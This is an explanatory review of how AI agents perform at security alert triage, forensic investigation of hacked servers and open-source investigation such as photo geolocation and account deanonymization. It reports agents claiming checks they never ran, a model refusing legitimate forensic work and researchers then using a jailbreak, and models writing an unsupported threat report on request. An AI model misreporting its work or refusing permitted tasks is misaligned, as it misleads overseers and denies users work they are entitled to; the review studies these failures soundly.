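Sorting alerts this way is safe only if the agent closes very few that are real attacks. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a product that closes emails its agent judges harmless, so analysts never review them.

The agent tested by Begimher and colleagues recognised 97.1% of real attacks but wrongly flagged 85 of 319 harmless cases. The researchers estimate that experienced human analysts catch 85–90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of harmless alerts, but they based this estimate on operational data, not on the same cases. Real attacks made up 60% of the test cases, far more than in most alert queues.

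Begimher and colleagues weight missed attacks more heavily than false alarms, partly because a miss can leave an intruder inside the system. They also argue that a false alarm often means the agent was cautious about unclear evidence, while a miss more likely means it overlooked evidence or made something up.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found a much worse result in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, which the agents had to investigate by searching a live log system. This is harder than the triage task in SIABench, which supplies the relevant network recording with each alert. They tested five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best design closed 40.4% of the attack alerts as harmless, and the worst closed 70.2%.

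Many of these mistakes followed searches that returned nothing, which may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. One design, which chooses each search after reading the last result, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did.

An agent can also report the result of a check it never ran. The security company Elastic warns that a model may call a malicious file clean and cite a result from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, without having queried it.

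Asking the agent to review its own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In the first design, the agent made most of its changes without any new evidence, so it was usually reinterpreting what it had already read.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides. On the same alerts and with the same model, the system missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with 2 cents for the cheapest design.

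The 3.1% miss rate is probably too optimistic for a typical company. Two types of web-server alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A simple rule that escalated those two types would have missed five of the attack alerts, two fewer than the new system. The team had also adjusted the system's instructions using other alerts from the same recorded attack. The system missed 1 of 20 attack alerts in a second recording, which is a somewhat better test.

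The debate between agents doesn't explain the improvement in recall either. On a subset with 54 attack alerts, the investigating agent caught 50 of them on its own, the same number as the full system. The other two agents mainly reduced false alarms, from five to one.

Newer models did not reliably catch every attack. On the same subset and with the same software, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B also caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts. Gemma4 31B caught all 54 but raised 31 false alarms, and the older GPT-OSS 120B caught only 33.

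*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) tested two other recent models on alerts from a large company. It scored them against decisions the company's analysts had made in their daily work, so some apparent misses may be analyst errors. Without instructions tailored to the company, Kimi-K2.6 missed about 29% of the real threats in one set of password-theft alerts and wrongly flagged about 82% of the harmless ones. That set had only eight real threats, but the result shows that a model can flag most harmless alerts and still miss attacks.

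Chen and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the agent's instructions until it caught every real threat in a sample of past alerts. They then tested it on alerts from a later period, using DeepSeek-V3.2. It still caught every threat in three of the four alert types, but it missed about 12 of 60 in the fourth, which covered suspicious programs. They therefore recommend that analysts keep checking a sample of the alerts the agent has closed, and that the team rewrite the instructions as soon as a real threat turns up among them.

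## Examining disks, memory and network captures

After confirming an attack, a team has to work out what the intruder did on each affected machine. The evidence is usually a copy of the machine's disk or memory, a recording of its network traffic, or a mix of these. In a July 2026 test on ten hacked servers, the best of 23 models earned 79.0% of the points for finding and explaining problems, and no model fully solved any server. The agents did well with traces that an alert led them to, but much worse with persistence mechanisms, which let an intruder come back after the clean-up.

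### Programs for each kind of evidence

A disk snapshot is a frozen copy of a machine's files. On a Linux server, an agent can read most of it with ordinary commands that list files, search their text and show when each one last changed. Windows disks are harder to read because Windows keeps its settings and event logs in binary files. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told agents to search these files with "strings", a program that prints any readable text inside a binary file. The program doesn't decode the times and event numbers that Windows stores in binary form, so a dedicated event-log reader would show more.

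An agent should never be able to change the evidence. Wang and colleagues supplied read-only copies, and the training organisation SANS reports that the fourth-placed agent in its Find Evil contest enforces read-only access in code.

A memory dump is a copy of a machine's working memory at one moment. It can show which programs were running and which addresses they were connected to, even if the intruder has since deleted the program files. Jajodia and colleagues gave their agent Volatility, an established program that rebuilds lists of running programs and connections from a dump. An agent can also search the dump for plain text, but the result depends heavily on the search terms. When a hint about the file type was removed from a question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched only for web addresses with endings such as .exe and .zip, and missed the right one, which ended in .php.

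A network capture records the data that machines sent each other. The usual program for reading one from the command line is TShark, which can filter the traffic and count connections. In an example from Jajodia and colleagues, TShark's output revealed a port scan. If the capture contains a suspicious file, the agent can extract it and examine it with another program, such as PDFiD for PDFs or oledump for Office documents.

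These programs decode the data, while the model chooses which to run and interprets the output. A reviewer can therefore rerun a command and get the same output, but has to judge separately whether it was the right command and whether the model interpreted the output correctly.

### Combining the output into a timeline

Suppose the technician in Dana's case had also saved her laptop's memory and network traffic. The agent would take the timed events from each source, convert them to one time zone and sort them:

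| Source | Time as recorded | Time in UTC | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 15:42 local | 14:42 | Dana opens the attachment |
| Disk | 15:44 local | 14:44 | The scheduled task appears |
| Memory | 14:44 UTC | 14:44 | The hidden program starts |
| Network capture | 14:45 UTC | 14:45 | The laptop contacts an unknown address |

Each source also provides information that the others lack. The capture shows that the laptop contacted the address, and the memory dump may show which program made the connection. If the agent did not convert the disk times, the connection would appear to come 57 minutes before Dana opened the attachment, and the agent might wrongly rule out the attachment as the cause.

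Intruders also tamper with times and logs. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the attacker forged the date on a malicious file on one server and cleared the sign-in log on another. On the second server, models earned about three-quarters of the points for the attack timeline but almost none for finding evidence of the password guessing that began the attack. They probably took that first event from an alert. A timeline can therefore look complete even when its first entry has no independent support.

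### Ten hacked servers

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology set up eight Linux and two Windows servers and attacked them over a network. They chose the attacks to resemble those on 372 real cloud machines. All eight Linux attacks installed a program that mines cryptocurrency. Such a program is fairly easy to notice because it runs constantly and connects to outside addresses. An intruder who copied a few files and left might be much harder to find.

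The team designed each attack so that 30–40% of the attacker's actions would trigger alerts and the rest would only leave changes on the disk. That range therefore doesn't show how often real attacks trigger alerts.

Each agent received the disk snapshot, the alerts, a scan for known software flaws and a check of the server's settings. It then wrote reports on the intrusion, the flaws and the settings, along with a clean-up plan. The scoring used 280 checkpoints, each covering one item such as a malicious file. For detection, an agent could earn one point for finding the item, one for citing evidence and one for linking it correctly to the attack. For planning, it could earn one point for a correct fix and another if the fix was complete and included a check that it had worked.

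| Model | Detection | Planning | Detection of persistence mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% | 79.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 72.5% | 40.7% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% | 48.7% |

Opus 4.7's averages cover only nine servers because it refused to work on the tenth. On those nine, it still leads Opus 4.6 on detection (79.0% against 77.9%). If the refusal counted as zero, its detection score would be 71.1%, the eighth highest.

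Across all 23 models, average detection was 75.4% for intrusion traces such as malicious programs, files and addresses, and 58.8% for persistence mechanisms. Planning how to remove persistence mechanisms averaged only about 37%, partly because an agent can't plan to remove something it hasn't found.

These detection scores are closer to recall than to precision. The rules penalise invented files and flaws, but they don't deduct points when an agent calls a harmless file malicious. An agent that flagged hundreds of harmless files could still score well.

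### A login script that no alert covered

On one Linux server, the attacker guessed the password of root, the account with full control, installed a miner, and then added three persistence mechanisms. Five alerts covered the successful guess, the miner, its outside connection, a suspicious timed task and a change to a program that starts automatically, presumably the new system service.

| Persistence mechanism | When it runs | Covered by an alert | Models that found it |
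|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in root's list of timed tasks | At set times | Yes | 23 of 23 |
| New system service | When the server starts | Presumably | 23 of 23 |
| Addition to root's ".bashrc" file | When root opens a command window | No | 8 of 23 |

An agent that follows the alerts opens the list of scheduled tasks, then the service, then the miner's file. These explain every alert, so the investigation looks finished. But no alert leads to the code the attacker added to ".bashrc", an ordinary settings file found on most Linux machines. If the company removes only what the agent reported, that code stays and runs the next time an administrator logs in as root.

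The reliable way to find the addition is to check every place where Linux can start a program automatically, whether or not anything there looks wrong. Such a search could earn up to three points at one checkpoint, but no model averaged more than 0.67. Even the eight models that found the addition may not have searched everywhere.

Agents do find some changes that no alert covers. The attacker entered one server through Docker, a system for running packaged software, and changed root's ".bashrc". Nearly every model found that change, although no alert covered it. On a third server, two alerts covered only the attacker's remote session and its connection, but most models still found the login key and start-up script that the attacker had left. However, only two models noticed that an ordinary account could run commands as root without a password, a weakness that the attack had not created.

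Agents therefore seem to find silent traces when a lead they are already following points to them. For example, a search for the miner's file name would find any script containing that name. More alerts don't necessarily help. Average detection was 70% on the server with two alerts and 63% on one with fifteen, where the attack was more complicated.

An attacker can also get in without triggering an alert. On one Windows server, the attacker guessed a helpdesk password and then took full control through a badly protected service. All seven alerts concerned what happened afterwards. Almost every model described those later steps, but nearly all missed how the attacker got in. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed changing the weak password and securing the service. The other models' plans would have removed the attacker's programs but let the attacker return the same way. The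 sign-ins were recorded in the Windows event logs, so the advice to search those logs with "strings" may explain some of these misses.

### Better instructions and clean-up plans

All 23 models scored lower on planning than on detection. Their first step was usually right, such as stopping the miner or deleting its file, but they tended to leave out the remaining steps, like replacing stolen passwords, blocking the attacker's address or checking that the company's own software still worked.

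The instructions partly explain this. Those for the Linux servers required a prioritised plan but didn't tell agents to verify the fixes or consider side effects, which they had to do to earn the second planning point.

Wang and colleagues then gave some models a written routine for investigating and cleaning up a server, along with report templates. These models could evidently do much more than they had done without the routine. GPT-5.4's planning score on the server with the altered login script rose from 26% to 83%. Across all servers, Opus 4.7's detection of persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%, and its planning score for them rose from 49% to 75%.

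The routine contained no answers for the test servers, but it came from the team behind a commercial incident-response product, and its templates may have suited the checklist unusually well. It also lowered GLM-5.1's detection by 12 points on one server and 11 on another. The researchers suspect that the model stopped looking once it reached the end of the list. A team could instead have an ordinary script list every automatic start-up location. The agent could then examine the entries and look for anything the list doesn't cover.

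### Comparison with an ordinary scanner

Wang and colleagues also ran a conventional scanner on the same disks. It checks files against known malware, software versions against known flaws, and settings against fixed rules.

| What it had to detect | Scanner | Average of 23 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion traces | 43.6% | 75.4% | 88.4% (Qwen3.7 Plus) |
| Persistence mechanisms | 2.1% | 58.8% | 79.0% (Qwen3.7 Max) |
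| Unsafe settings | 20.7% | 69.1% | 84.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Software flaws | 50.0% | 63.3% | 86.7% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

The comparison favours the agents because they had the alerts and the results of the earlier checks, while the scanner had only the disk. Even so, GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 did worse than the scanner on software flaws. The agents' largest lead is in persistence mechanisms, which this scanner barely covers. A program built to list everything that starts automatically would be much harder to beat there, although someone would still have to decide which entries were malicious.

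### Judges that were also contestants

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro scored the reports. All three were also among the models tested, so each graded its own work, and one of the three ranked first.

Favouritism probably didn't decide the main results. Each judge's score counted for a third of the average. On the nine servers that Opus 4.7 examined, it scored about 3 points higher on planning than the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Opus judge would have had to inflate its own planning scores by about 10 points to produce that lead. Wang and colleagues found no judge that noticeably favoured its own model family, and the GPT judge was the strictest overall. Opus 4.7's lead on detection is less secure, because the Opus judge could have created it by inflating its own scores by about 3 points.

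The judges could also have made the same mistakes as each other, which averaging wouldn't remove. To check, a security expert graded ten reports on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The average difference was 0.15 points, and the judges were slightly stricter than the expert. This is good evidence that the judges applied the checklist properly, although it comes from only one expert. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, which did well, so it would be useful for an outside group to repeat the test, which is public.

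### Answering set questions about the evidence

SIABench, the March 2026 test by Jajodia and colleagues, gives agents more guidance. Its 25 investigations contain 229 questions, which the agent receives one at a time. The evidence includes memory dumps, network captures, malicious files and phishing emails. The table shows the average share of questions that three of the 11 models answered correctly in each investigation:

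| Type of evidence | Investigations | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fully solved by Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and disk | 7 | 57.0% | 76.3% | 78.6% | 3 |
| Malicious files | 6 | 58.9% | 75.7% | 74.4% | 1 |
| Network captures | 8 | 50.6% | 88.4% | 88.5% | 2 |
| Emails, logs and other | 4 | 72.6% | 80.5% | 84.5% | 2 |

Models have improved most on network captures since GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 88.5% on the questions in these investigations but fully solved only two of the eight. A network investigation has about 11 questions, and if each answer has an 88.5% chance of being right, the chance of getting all 11 right is about 26%, which is close to two in eight.

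Newer models did not improve everywhere. On the one memory investigation rated hard, Sonnet 4.5 answered 5 of 15 questions and GPT-5 answered 4, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8. One investigation isn't enough to establish a decline, but it shows that a model with a high average can still do very poorly on a difficult case.

The way models fail has also changed. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of questions and answered another 19.2% wrongly. GPT-5 gave up on only 0.4% and answered 14.9% wrongly. GPT-5 failed less often, but about three-quarters of its failures were wrong answers, compared with about two-fifths of GPT-4o's. An investigator can see at once that an agent has given up, but has to check an answer to find out that it is wrong.

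For some models, the number of steps is a weak sign of whether the answer is right. Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 4.5 steps when it reached a right answer and about 7 when it reached a wrong one. GPT-5 showed no consistent difference, so a team would have to test this sign on its own model before relying on it.

GPT-5 flagged the questions as breaking its usage rules, so the researchers tested it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around such rules. An ordinary user might get more refusals and a lower score.

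### Scenarios published after training

Solutions to the SIABench investigations are online, so models may have seen them during training. Jajodia and colleagues therefore tested three models on network investigations published after the models' training data ended.

On seven of these, with 68 questions in total, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60.3% correctly and GPT-4o answered 36.8%, compared with averages of 68.6% and 50.6% on the main test's network captures. The researchers conclude from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead in both tests that memorised solutions had little influence. The lead is weak evidence for this, since memorised answers could have raised both models' scores without changing their order. The drops of 8 and 14 points could come from memorisation, harder investigations, or both. The newer questions also kept their original wording, including hints, which should have made them easier.

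GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions correctly on four further investigations, and GPT-4o answered 15. GPT-5's result is reassuring, but most of these investigations were rated easy, and 20 questions are too few to show which model is better. The researchers left out Sonnet 4.5, the top scorer on the main test, because few suitable investigations had appeared since its training data ended. Its 81.7% average has therefore not been checked on newer investigations.

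### Alerts with the traffic attached

The other part of SIABench has 135 network alerts, 55 of them real. The agent receives each alert with a recording of the relevant traffic and decides whether the alert is real. Jajodia and colleagues ran four models on it:

| Model | Real alerts recognised | False alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 of 55 | 80 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 of 55 | 73 of 80 |
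| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 of 55 | 68 of 80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 of 55 | 46 of 80 |

GPT-5 did far better here than at judging long system logs, and it raised no false alarms. But the test included only 80 false alerts, so its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 4%, enough for false alarms to far outnumber real attacks where attacks are rare.

The researchers also made the task simpler than usual by cutting the traffic into pieces of about 10,000 packets, so the agent never had to find the right recording. The traffic came from two public collections that may be in the models' training data. When Tsegai and colleagues made agents search for the evidence themselves, the agents closed far more real alerts as harmless, although those agents also ran on an older model.

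## Investigating from public sources

In open-source investigation, nobody can search the whole web, anyone can add to it, and a page may change after an agent has read it. By contrast, an investigator can search all of an exported log or a copied disk, and neither changes.

Agents investigating from public sources have become good at narrowing down the possibilities but are much less reliable at finding the exact answer. In an October 2026 test, the best models placed more than half of 52 photographs within 25 kilometres of the right spot, but none came close to finding the exact spot every time. In another 2026 test, an agent correctly identified the person behind 67% of a set of online accounts and named the wrong person for about 7%.

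### Locating a photograph

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a burnt-out van beside a canal, and a reporter needs to know where the van stood. An agent starts by listing clues, such as the language on a shop sign, the shape of the licence plates and the markings on the road. It uses them to propose a town, then checks the photograph against maps and other pictures of the town. The image file may also contain coordinates, but many social media sites remove them on upload.

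A model can describe these steps without carrying them out. In 2023, a tester for Bellingcat, a group that investigates from public sources, gave Microsoft's Bing chatbot a street photograph from Ottawa that contained no camera data. Bellingcat's *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?* reports that the chatbot supplied a camera model and exposure settings anyway, and cited an online photo album that didn't exist. Its coordinates were only a few hundred metres off, but the tester had already told it the city.

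To confirm a proposed location, a person checks fixed features one at a time against satellite or street-level pictures, such as the bend in a canal or the order of the buildings on a street. The most useful features are ones the agent didn't use to find the place. If it chose a town because of a bakery's name, finding the bakery there proves little, because the bakery may belong to a chain with forty branches. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure, in which a search for a blurred shopfront returns similar shops in several cities and the model settles on one that doesn't fit the rest of the scene.

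The maps themselves can be wrong. On Yandex Maps, copied squares of forest covered a Russian military site near St Petersburg, but other providers' images showed the buildings underneath (Strick, 2026, *OSINT Field Notes #13*), so it is worth checking more than one provider.

### Bellingcat's location tests

In June 2025, Bellingcat asked 20 models to identify where 25 of its own unpublished holiday photographs, taken on every continent, had been shot. It compared the models' results with those of Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens, and the other models did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025).

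Two months later, Bellingcat tested 24 models on 20 of the photographs, leaving out five it had since published. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* ranked Google's AI Mode first. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the older OpenAI model that had won in June. In one case, o4-mini-high had named the right street, while GPT-5 in its Thinking mode named the wrong country. OpenAI had meanwhile stopped offering o4-mini-high to subscribers, so investigators who had relied on it couldn't switch back to it.

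Another photograph showed a beach hotel at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models identified the country but named Scheveningen, another seaside town with a Ferris wheel. Scheveningen's wheel stands on a pier, so a person comparing the two scenes could have ruled it out quickly. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro placed the photograph in France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk.

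Twenty photographs are too few to rank 24 models with much confidence, and a newer Bellingcat test has superseded these results. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) gave current models 52 unpublished photographs, including harder ones, and asked for a single set of coordinates for each. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 kilometres of the correct location, and several models placed at least 10 of the 52 within one kilometre. An error of 25 kilometres gives a reporter a good area to search but is far too large for a published location.

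The usual scoring method hides this difference. It comes from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a street scene is. On the world map, a guess that is *d* kilometres off earns about 5,000 × e^(−*d*/1,492) points. A guess 500 metres off earns 4,998 points, and one 5 kilometres off earns 4,983. Postma and Ramalho added a logarithmic score, in which an improvement from 5 kilometres to 500 metres counts as much as one from 500 kilometres to 50.

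### Models against expert players

Bellingcat ran its 2026 test after Anthropic claimed in September that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities" at locating outdoor photographs. Anthropic had compared the models with GeoGuessr players.

*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang et al., 2026) tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the GeoGuessr world championships. Claude Opus 4.8 came first among the models, with an average score equivalent to an error of 207 kilometres. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged the equivalent of 70 kilometres. The conditions were unequal, since players had one minute and a map to click on, while agents had up to 40 steps and no map. When the researchers stopped agents from moving along the street, Opus 4.8's score improved to the equivalent of an error of about 110 kilometres, probably because it wasted fewer steps.

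Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible for finding the region, but neither test supports it for finding the exact place. The five models that were best at naming places got the country right in 82–89% of cases and the street in only 27–46%, although the street figures come from just 11 questions. Jiang and colleagues found a similar drop with 2,524 photographs of streets, shops and housing:

| System | Within 500 m | Within 25 km | Within 750 km |
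|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.3% | 39.4% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 14.9% | 54.7% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash with added checks | 16.9% | 60.0% | 85.9% |

With the added checks, the model proposes up to three places and then looks for evidence for and against each one. This raised the share of photographs placed within 750 kilometres by 7 percentage points, but raised the share placed within 500 metres by only 2.

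Web search doesn't reliably help. In the test by Mao and colleagues, it improved the championship scores of 7 of 13 models, but Gemini 3.5 Flash used up its steps searching and scored zero in all 42 rounds. Under the test's scoring, agents earned some points for any guess and none for admitting they didn't know, although an investigator would usually prefer the admission.

A model's reasons can be less reliable than its answer, so checking them may not be a safe way for a reviewer to save time. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' explanations with those of three champion players. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 91.2% of scenes, within the experts' range of 90–97%. But when explanations were scored out of 100 on how well they matched an expert's, the best model, GPT-4.1, got 43.7, while the experts averaged 56.7 against one another. In one case, Gemini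 2.5 Pro correctly placed a scene in Ukraine but wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact location, even though it had no search tool.

### Establishing where an image came from

A person who knows where a photograph was taken may still need to find out who took it, when, and whether it is genuine. They usually start with a reverse image search, which looks for copies of the picture by comparing colours, shapes and textures. They then trace the copies back to the original publication and check its date, caption and credit.

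In a 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, chatbots mostly described the picture in words and searched for that description, according to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). This is much less precise than searching with the image itself, because one description can fit many pictures. An OpenAI model mistook a photograph of a kitchen damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one of a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, because both showed a partly collapsed ceiling.

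The Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten published news photographs and asked for the place, date and photographer. Only 14 of 280 answers, or 5%, had all three right. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, did best but succeeded only slightly more than a quarter of the time.

One photograph showed people walking through floodwater in Valencia, Spain, in October 2024. Perplexity used a licence plate, the buildings and the muddy water to identify the flood, then searched for photographers who had covered it. It got all three answers right. Grok identified many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach". Because the other clues pointed to Europe, it placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

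The Tow Center found that models that misidentified where a photo was taken often got the date and photographer wrong too. For example, an agent that mistakes a photo of a flood elsewhere for one of Venice will search for Venice floods and find real ones, but their dates and photographers won't be the right ones for the photo. Such answers can be fully consistent with each other, so consistency is no reason to trust them. A reviewer should confirm the location before reading the rest.

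Some chatbots also reported checks they had never run. Copilot attributed a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar to a "John Smith" in Moscow. It claimed to have confirmed this with the file's metadata, three reverse image searches and US copyright records. A log of its tool calls would have shown that it had run none of these checks.

### Telling real images from fakes

All ten Tow Center photographs were genuine, but every model labeled at least one as AI-generated. The stated reason was often that no news outlet had published the picture. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph from Gaza on these grounds. As with log searches, failing to find a match is weak evidence. *EviScene* (2026) instructs its image-checking agent to conclude only that the query found no match, and to treat similar-looking results as candidates that still need checking.

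Models also mistake fake images for real ones. AFP (2025) found that Gemini and Copilot had accepted as genuine a fake protest photograph made with Google's Gemini.

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that combines many of the other ways a person can check a picture. It can magnify details, read text in the image, show the file's metadata and any attached record of its origin, and search a database of known fakes. Metadata can be missing or forged, so finding the original publication or speaking to the photographer usually gives stronger evidence.

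A model's suggestions are most useful for newly posted pictures, which may have no earlier copy to find. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center test could read blurred signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact location. A person could then compare that location with street-level pictures.

### Full Fact's 39 errors

In February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking chatbots about claims they were about to publish fact checks on. They used ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models, and recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, several models described an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real.

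The count of 39 errors doesn't show how often chatbots are wrong, because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions its reporters asked. The error rate would be 39% if they asked 100 questions, but about 1% if they asked 4,000. The questions were also probably harder than everyday ones, because they were about claims that fact-checkers had chosen to investigate.

Full Fact lists 39 errors, 33 from before it published its articles and 6 from afterwards. One of these errors can cover wrong answers from several models. For instance, all three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook a video of a September 2025 march for footage of a march in May 2026, and this counts as one error.

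Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that the charity had used a developer channel instead of the public website. OpenAI also objected to the channel and added that the questions contained links to social media posts, not the images themselves. These are good reasons not to apply the results to the public versions, but they matter less to an investigator whose software uses the same developer channel.

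Full Fact has also started testing chatbots with a fixed set of questions, which makes it possible to calculate error rates. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 questions that the charity asked leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. The questions concern facts and public policy, so the results don't provide the missing error rate for images.

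### Linking names, accounts and organisations

In Dana's case, the firm may want to know who registered the lookalike domain. Suppose the registration record gives the name Peter Novak. An agent searches for the name and finds a forum account, a small web-design company and a professional profile, each apparently belonging to a Peter Novak. These may be three different people, and the intruder may have registered the domain under a stranger's name.

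A person has to check each of these links separately and look for facts that contradict it. If the forum user mentions living in Canada while the web designer has never left Prague, the match is probably wrong. An agent may also overlook relevant names. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a 2026 survey, describes language models that sort documents well but systematically miss attackers' names and the technical traces they leave.

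Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how accurately models link accounts to people. For their largest test on the open web, they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest.

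| Test | Correctly identified (recall) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users, open web | 67% | 90% |
| Two smaller groups of Reddit users, open web | 25–52% | 72–90% |
| 33 scientists in redacted interviews, open web | 9 of 33 | 82% |
| 987 LinkedIn profiles, matched to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45.1% | 99% |

The system in the last row chose from a fixed list and answered only when it was very confident. Recall was 33.0% at 99% precision in another of the paper's measurements, which used a list of about the same size, so the 45.1% figure seems to depend on the exact setup.

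Real investigations are likely to be harder. The people in the main test had made no effort to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. They expect recall to be lower elsewhere but argue that wrong guesses should be no more common.

Even if they are right, precision could fall sharply when few accounts belong to people the agent could find, as it does for alerts when real attacks are rare. If an agent examined 1,000 accounts and only 100 belonged to such people, it would produce 67 correct names and 74 wrong ones at the rates from the main test.

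The interview test shows how a person can catch such mistakes. There was no answer key, so the researchers checked each proposed scientist against the interview. They rejected 2 of the agent's 11 identifications because details in the interview contradicted the scientist's academic profile. They can't be certain that the other 9 are right.

### A fictional organisation

Models can also draw bad conclusions from a small set of documents. For *Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs in OSINT Investigations*, Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues at South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research invented an organisation called the CtrlZ Society. They gave eight models made-up material about it, including social media posts, a news article and a domain registration record.

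A domain registrar's location is weak evidence of where its customers are, yet many of the models suggested that the group might be in Iceland because it had registered its domain through a company there. When the researchers asked about possible mistakes, all the models acknowledged that this guess could be wrong, so asking an agent to challenge its own conclusions is worthwhile. Its reply still needs checking, because agents can also abandon correct answers when they reconsider them, as the alert tests showed.

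All eight models resisted some leading questions, rejecting the suggestion that the group had links to foreign intelligence services and the claim that it was extremist. The researchers then asked for an intelligence summary asserting that the group was a credible and imminent threat, which the evidence didn't support. They write that most models refused, but their results table marks five of the eight as complying.

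Meta's model was one of the five, although the researchers had rated it highly for linking accounts, tracing evidence and the overall investigation. A model can therefore analyse the evidence well and still write a false report when the instructions call for one. The study rated models only as high, medium or low on most tasks, and it included old models such as Claude 3 and Qwen 2.5, so it is weak evidence of how often current models fail this way.

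Newer models still have trouble with misleading questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test in which six chatbots answered questions about the day's news. The best answered about 95% correctly, but accuracy dropped sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. An investigator who asks when Novak registered the domain implies that he did. It is safer to ask who registered it and what evidence points to someone other than Novak.

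### Repeated claims and changing pages

Investigators often look for a second source, but one that copied the claim from the first adds little. Suppose each of three websites has a 10% chance of publishing a particular false claim. If they check it independently, the chance that all three publish it is 0.1%. If two of them copy the first, the chance is 10%. An agent that finds the claim on all three sites can't tell from the agreement alone whether they checked it independently.

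Some publishers repeat claims deliberately. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that networks of pro-Kremlin outlets produced large numbers of articles before generative AI was widely available, and that at least one such site now uses it to publish more. For the test, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

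This is encouraging, but NewsGuard had already fact-checked the stories, and the chatbots may have found similar fact-checks online. There may be none for a false claim about an obscure person.

False corroboration can also appear in an otherwise correct answer. Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but then wrongly claimed that King Charles had expressed concerns about the mayor's policies, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. A reviewer who checked only that the linked pages contained the claim would have accepted it.

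Baloyi and colleagues recommend checking results with several models, but agreement between models is weak confirmation. When Full Fact asked about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, Grok and ChatGPT both misidentified the location as Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT added a street name and a date. The models may have been trained on the same pages or found the same false posts. It is better to trace each claim to whoever first made it, ask how they knew, and count the independent origins instead of the pages that repeat the claim.

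Chatbots' answers also change as the web changes. Some chatbots corrected their mistakes after Full Fact published its articles, and cited those articles as evidence. This helps readers, but a reporter can't use such an answer as independent confirmation of the article it cites. Grok corrected a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly denied that he was mayor of New York. Investigators should save a dated copy of every page they rely on, because the same search may later give a different result.

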